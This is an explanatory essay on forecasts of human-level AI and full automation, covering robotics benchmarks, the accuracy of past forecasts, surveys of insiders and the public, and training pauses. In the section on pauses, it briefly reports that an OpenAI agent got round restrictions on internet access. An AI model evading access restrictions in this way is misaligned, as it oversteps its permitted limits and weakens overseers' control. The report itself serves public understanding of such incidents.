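| No training on the task | All robots, tasks rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty | 30.7% |
| No training on the task | All robots, tasks rated 9 or 10 | 0.4% |
| 100 demonstrations | Two-armed robot, five tasks, best model | 93.6% |
| 100 demonstrations | Research-grade single arm, five tasks, best model | 84% |
| 100 demonstrations | Humanoid, five tasks, every model | 0% |

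The high scores required demonstrations from the same site and the same robot. A household robot would have to work without them, since its owner won't demonstrate every chore 100 times. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. π0.5, the model that scored 93.6% and 84%, averaged only 36.4% on seven other real-world tasks in *LM-X* (2026), which introduced a competing model that averaged 73.5%.

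People wearing virtual-reality headsets had steered the humanoid through the same five tasks to record the demonstrations, so its body was good enough for the work. It failed completely because it lacked the skill to control that body, which is less discouraging than if the body itself had been inadequate.

Figure reports better results for a humanoid in unfamiliar places. In September it sent robots into 30 homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed 56% of attempts. A version without the video training completed 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that a partly finished chore counted as a failure, as did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety. However, Figure ran the test itself and had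 trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere.

Language models without robotics training are also starting to control robots, with very uneven results. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, after five practice attempts at each. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and it played the toy piano and used the abacus perfectly. But in 90 attempts, the nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

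### The case that robots will follow quickly

If AI can do the work of robotics researchers, it can write control software, build simulations and design better robot bodies. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), employees with no robotics expertise programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Those who had Claude's help finished tasks in about half the time of those without it. After later experiments, Anthropic described a pattern in which models first help people, then need people's help, and finally do most of the work themselves. It had seen the same pattern in cybersecurity. The newer models still had trouble moving the ball precisely.

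Better control tools can improve a robot's performance without a new robot or a new model. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts. With control tools that OpenAI's coding agent helped develop, it succeeded in all ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

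*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested whether AI could improve a robot's control programs by exploring what works. In simulated scenes new to the programs, the success rate rose from 0% to 86.4% for stacking bowls and from 9.1% to 81.8% for fastening screws. It rose only to 18.2% for inserting a key and stayed at 0% for storing a laptop and headphones.

Better simulators could also replace some of the slow trials. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a video-generating model predicted how robots' movements would turn out. Across six robot-control models, its estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. That is a small sample, but an accurate simulator would let automated researchers try thousands of ideas without using a robot.

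Language models already do surprisingly well against robot-specific models. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the same task 901 times. The language model got further in 394 comparisons, the robot-specific model in 265, and the rest were ties.

Language models are still too slow to replace the systems that keep a robot upright. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, but language models made fewer than one every two seconds. The models do better when they choose what the robot should do and a trained controller handles balance and movement. Some could also train simple controllers themselves.

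The most optimistic dated forecast comes from Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, who told Hindustan Times in 2026 that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself. He expects AI to chain individual movements into complex tasks once robots can make those movements reliably. Achieving that reliability is the difficult part, since robots were still far from assembling furniture in February. *The Rise of Generalist Robots*, from DCO, an intergovernmental organisation for the digital economy, is more cautious and lists general-purpose robots doing mixed logistics and assembly tasks as a possible turning point in 2030.

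### What AI can't easily speed up

Finding out how soon a robot will wear out takes time. The robot company Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, a test takes nearly eight months. Engineers can bend the wire faster or use AI to predict where it will break, but they still have to check the prediction on real wire.

Safety testing can take longer. To be 95% confident that a robot injures someone less than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours without an injury. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would take about four years to accumulate those hours, while 10,000 robots would take 15 days. A company therefore needs a large fleet to prove safety quickly, but few customers will accept that many robots until the company has proved they are safe. A major design change could mean starting the tests again.

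Factory capacity affects how widely people use a capability more than when it first appears. One working robot is enough to show that a machine can do a plumber's job. HLMI and FAOL also require the machine to be cheaper than the plumber, which may depend on mass production. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan. But few of the robots sold are doing ordinary jobs yet. According to the same article, entertainment, research and training-data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

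Given these limits, a delay of several years after strong cognitive AI arrives is plausible. The limits are weaker evidence for a delay of several decades, because larger fleets would shorten testing and data collection, and AI could reduce the number of designs that need testing.

### Ability and use

An AI system may be able to do a job years before anyone employs it to do so. The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which leaves out physical work, and then estimates how long several further developments will take:

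| Forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as Alexander defines it | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Further wait until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No useful estimate |
| Further wait until AI is clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| Further wait until AI with its own laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

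All three waits start from AGI. The third row is close to the interval between human-level AI and full human capability, except that a different system may excel in each field. Alexander expects this wait to be short because AI has often gone from worse than a child to expert within a few years, and the gap between expert and genius is smaller. But he says it could be longer because there is less training data from people at the very top.

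The last row goes well beyond full human capability, but it shows how much uncertainty the physical world adds. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this wait lasts more than 50 years. One reason is that engineers may need to build and use one generation of technology before they can work out the next.

His ten-year median for use depends on how long companies take to adopt AI and how long governments take to allow it. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, and AI has spread faster so far. AI could also do much of the installation and staff training itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer wait, although he puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's driverless cars at only about five years.

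Adding the medians gives a rough date of 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs. This is a forecast of AI's use rather than its ability, and it falls ten years after Alexander expects human-level AI. The same addition puts AI smarter than the top geniuses in about 2038, six years before AI does half of those jobs. This order fits Alexander's view that, in most futures, superhuman AI will exist before ordinary AI has finished spreading.

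It is a mistake to treat a forecast of what AI will be able to do as a forecast of lost jobs. In 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, and named perception and physical manipulation among the main obstacles. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared those estimates with changes in employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. Employment did less well in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, but wages rose in every group. Employment and pay both rose in the occupations where AI was most applicable. These figures don't show whether machines could have done the work, and they end before companies began using coding agents widely.

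Adoption can also make a machine look more capable than it is. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. Owners can schedule a remote human expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated chores, so you can't tell from the number of homes with a NEO how many chores it can do alone.

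## How the forecasts have moved and how accurate they have been

People have been forecasting both milestones since the 1960s, so some of the predicted dates have already passed. The best-known early forecasts were far too early about when machines would match people. In the past few years, most errors have come from predicting advances too late, at least for questions that anyone can check.

### The old record

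Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such forecasts, gives 1985 as the predicted date. Simon's forecast covered the full range of human abilities, including physical work. Programs could already prove theorems in logic at the time, but sight and movement turned out to be much harder to automate, a pattern later called Moravec's paradox.

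Simon was bolder than most of his colleagues. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed old AI forecasts in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers often exaggerate how strong it was. In a 1973 survey of British and American computer scientists, almost everyone thought human-level computing was at least twenty years away, and many said fifty years or more.

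The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to base his forecasts on a trend instead of intuition. In 1988 he extrapolated the falling price of computing to estimate when a machine would match the human brain, and got 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. In 2009 he put the $1,000 machine 20 to 30 years away, which is 2029 to 2039, so his forecast for it slipped by nine years at most. People sometimes describe the change as a retreat from 2010 to 2040, but those dates are for computers of very different prices.

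Moravec's larger mistake was to expect that sufficiently powerful hardware would lead to human-level ability. Muehlhauser reports that, by one method of calculation associated with Moravec, anyone could rent the computing power of a brain for about $3 an hour by 2015. But nobody knew what program to run on it. Estimates of how much computing the brain does also differ by many orders of magnitude, so there was no agreed level of computing power that hardware had to reach.

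Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, made a much more careful version of the same argument in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford it. Her median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. By late 2023 she was giving dates in the mid-2030s, though for a slightly different milestone.

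Cotra erred in the opposite direction from Simon. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement each year, which halves the compute needed about every eight months. Over six years, Cotra's rate reduces it by a factor of about five, and the 2024 estimate by a factor of more than 700.

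By Muehlhauser's reading of a chart of published forecasts, the median date had moved about one year later each year up to 2016. He suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say it is 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later seems overconfident. The surveyed researchers' median for HLMI has since moved earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in the latest round, and the dates given by forecasters such as Hassabis and the AI Futures Project's members have moved faster than that.

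### Recent forecasts that came too late

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so many of his numbers are formal forecasts that he can't reinterpret. FrontierMath, in the first row of the table, is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems.

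| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
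| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but the mathematics and programming scores still far exceeded his expectations. His six-hour forecast for the time horizon looks about right. His median forecast for revenue across the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

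He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% is another doubling, to 20%, though it is easy to add two points and expect 12%.

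The largest error was in research mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and doing so could take several years, so the 28-year error is provisional. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He points out that by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems, which suggests that the researchers' forecast was much too late even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails.

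The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the same survey's median of 2042 for HLMI. Together, the medians imply that machines will outdo mathematicians at everything twelve years before they solve a problem of the kind mathematicians work on. Different respondents may have answered the two questions, but the mismatch is another reason not to treat either date as very precise.

An older set of forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters about a range of global risks and technologies, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that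 question and three on language-model tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

In the same tournament, these forecasters overestimated how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

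Forecasters who followed AI closely, and had a shorter period to predict, did better. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the year ahead, most of them recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of a site called AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
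|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using ordinary computer programs) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

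Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually open to fast progress. Their forecasts were close on most of the tests and too high on one, but they still predicted only half of the actual revenue.

Some forecasters who tried to learn from events moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, cut his chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because he had thought 2025 might bring a sudden jump in ability and it hadn't. He now expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that would have given about eight and a half hours by March 2026, when METR measured at least sixteen. His reasoning was sensible, but new models improved faster than he expected over the next half year. The forecasts that people shortened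 in November 2026 could also turn out to be wrong that quickly.

### Forecasts that came too early

The failures on the early side are mostly famous statements by people who run AI companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent forecasts, and by September 2026 it had settled five. Four had missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them.
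- Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win the olympiad gold medal by 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

The low success rate, one in five, partly reflects how the site selects and scores forecasts. It picks the most attention-grabbing claims and counts a forecast as entirely wrong even if it comes true a few months late. It judges Hinton's forecast by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice about training was wrong, but it is weak evidence about ability, because a hospital can keep employing radiologists after a machine reads scans better than they do. The site also has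 two language models check its verdicts, which makes the verdicts consistent but doesn't ensure that the criteria are right.

Todd is kinder to the company leaders. He thinks anyone who allowed six to eighteen months for what the leaders expected within six would have done well. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this rule inside Anthropic, where Claude was writing about four fifths of the code by the spring of 2026, but not in the software industry as a whole.

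The rule fits less well for forecasts of human-level AI. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that in 2023 Amodei had described something much like AGI as two to three years away, and that he was still saying two to three years some 20 months later. If the first forecast had been on course, only 4 to 16 months would have remained by then. Musk's dates moved more oddly. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and in November 2023 he said AI would surpass the smartest human in three years. His forecast for the end of 2025 had the earliest date of the three and was the first to fail.

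### Whether accuracy on tests carries over

Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. Forecasts of AGI may not be wrong by the same factor, but if the LEAP experts' median of 2050 were, AGI would arrive six years after 2026 instead of 24, in 2032.

The size of the correction depends on the question. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so a correction based on those questions would leave the 2050 date unchanged. Nobody knows whether full human capability will follow the pattern of mathematics scores or that of employment, and this is much of what forecasters disagree about.

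There is little good evidence that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting human-level AI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the year's test scores very slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but chance could easily explain the difference. Epoch AI gives a good reason not to expect a difference. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can forecast similar test scores and still disagree by many years about human-level AI. A correct forecast of FrontierMath scores can't settle their disagreement, because Erdil thinks the tests measure less of what matters.

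The 2022 tournament gave a similar result for another long-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This direct attempt to use short-range accuracy to decide whom to believe about the long range therefore failed. However, it concerned risks rather than dates, and 38 questions on assorted subjects are a rough measure of skill.

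Neither milestone has arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can yet have been proved too late. For example, a forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985 failed once 1985 had passed, but a forecast of 2116 can prove too late only if machines do all human work before then. The failures of Simon and Musk therefore don't show that people tend to forecast full human capability too early, just as the mathematics scores don't show that they tend to forecast it too late.

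Some cautious forecasts have proved correct. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed senior AI researchers in March 2016, none of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, and Muehlhauser wrote that year that he was confident HLMI would not arrive within ten. But ruling out a decade is much easier than naming the right one, and most of Etzioni's respondents answered only "more than 25 years". The tournament's next questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

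### Wide spreads and shared assumptions

Forecasters say they are very uncertain. The lower and upper quartiles for the first general AI system on Anthony's Metaculus page, October 2028 and June 2045, are almost 17 years apart. Individuals differ more than the pooled figures suggest. In a survey of the 100 most cited living AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, but the answers had a standard deviation of 110 years.

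The average of such scattered answers can still be good if the individual errors cancel, and in the 2022 tournament pooled forecasts were clearly more accurate than individual ones. But errors cancel only when they are independent. Suppose each of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by ten years. The average is typically wrong by one year if their errors are independent, but by about seven years if half of the variance in their errors comes from an assumption they all share. Asking a thousand more people would barely reduce that seven-year error.

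AI forecasters have often shared sources and assumptions. Muehlhauser noticed that expert opinion agreed closely with the hardware trends of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and suspected that this was because the experts had read their work. About 70% of the individual forecasts he looked at came from early AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists, or a single blogger's interviews. METR's time horizons are a similar shared source today. A commenter on Greenblatt's post called them the best data available but worried that everyone was relying on one data set that might not mean what they thought.

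In RAND's assessment of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates, and that their agreement makes the change more credible. Agreement adds credibility only to the extent that the methods are independent. Researchers who answer surveys read the compute models, Metaculus forecasters read both the surveys and the models, and all of them saw the same products appear after 2022. The shift may well be right, but the three methods together provide something closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

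RAND's other findings are more cautious. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes to check its methods against, that leading tests often stop being useful within two years of release because AI scores too well on them, and that the most influential forecasting models haven't been independently checked. They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date, and to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their examples of such events are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

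Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of the RAND report, while people directed the models, checked facts and revised the text. This doesn't invalidate the findings, but readers should check details against the original sources, since the mistaken claim that FAOL requires deployment got through the review. The report also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict, although it relied on models from three of those companies for its own first draft.

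### Who is asked

People's answers depend heavily on where they work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff's views with those of US adults. Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults in August 2026, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

| Expectation | Anthropic staff | US adults or workers |
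|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of the respondent's own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
| Average share of the respondent's own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |

The first row is more relevant to full human capability than most survey questions, because a Nobel-level discovery is exceptional work. But making one discovery in one field falls far short of matching the best people in every field.

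TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic staff, and about the same share of US adults, think today's AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff members expect AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19 to 40% of US adults think AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

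The staff don't rate today's AI more highly than the public does on this task, so having seen better models is probably not the main reason for their optimism. They may know more about how fast models improve from one version to the next. They also chose to work at an AI company, and they gain financially if its products succeed. Experience with AI explains some of the difference, since 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expect it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, twice the share among those who have never tried it. Among the staff the figure is 96%, still far higher than among regular users.

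People's answers also depend on the type of work they do. A far larger share of US workers than of Anthropic employees does manual or service jobs, and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that people in skilled trades, production and transport expect AI to take over the least of their work. A plumber and a programmer can hold the same views about AI and give very different answers about their own jobs. The same article reports that the median staff member expects AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. Insiders do have better information on that question, and the research feedback loop depends on the answer.

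Company leaders' forecasts over the past 18 months were more accurate than those of the public or the superforecasters, though this record again covers only tests and revenue. Public opinion is also moving closer to the leaders' views. In September, 44% of the 7,613 adults surveyed by Morning Consult expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five percentage points from August. With samples that large, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

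### Pauses and policy

Most forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In 2016 Muehlhauser listed "disinclination to proceed" because of safety concerns among the events that could make any forecast wrong, and this has started to happen. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

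Pauses of this length hardly change the dates. Two weeks is about 1% of a three-year forecast, and other companies keep working while chip factories and data centres continue to grow. Any adjustment for the delay applies only to forecasts made before the pauses, such as the LEAP medians of June and the Metaculus medians of July 2026. The AI Futures Project made its November forecast after the pauses, using measurements from the autumn.

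A longer halt, ordered by a government or agreed between companies, would matter much more. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of full human capability by 2030 if nobody intervenes, but also sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown that would cut that figure to 10%. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Including the possible slowdown moves her median date past 2030, although her opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

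It is unclear whether politics will slow AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very important that the government keep AI under human control. The heads of some leading AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump opposes one because he fears that China would gain an advantage. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three quarters of Democrats.

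Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If forecasts of early dates persuade governments to restrict AI training, the milestones will arrive later, and the forecasters will seem to have misjudged the technology.

A slowdown would probably delay the second milestone more than the first. Companies paused in 2026 because their systems had become capable enough to do damage, and they will have stronger reasons to pause as systems approach human level. If human-level AI arrived in 2029 and a three-year halt followed, a two-year gap between the milestones would grow to about five years.
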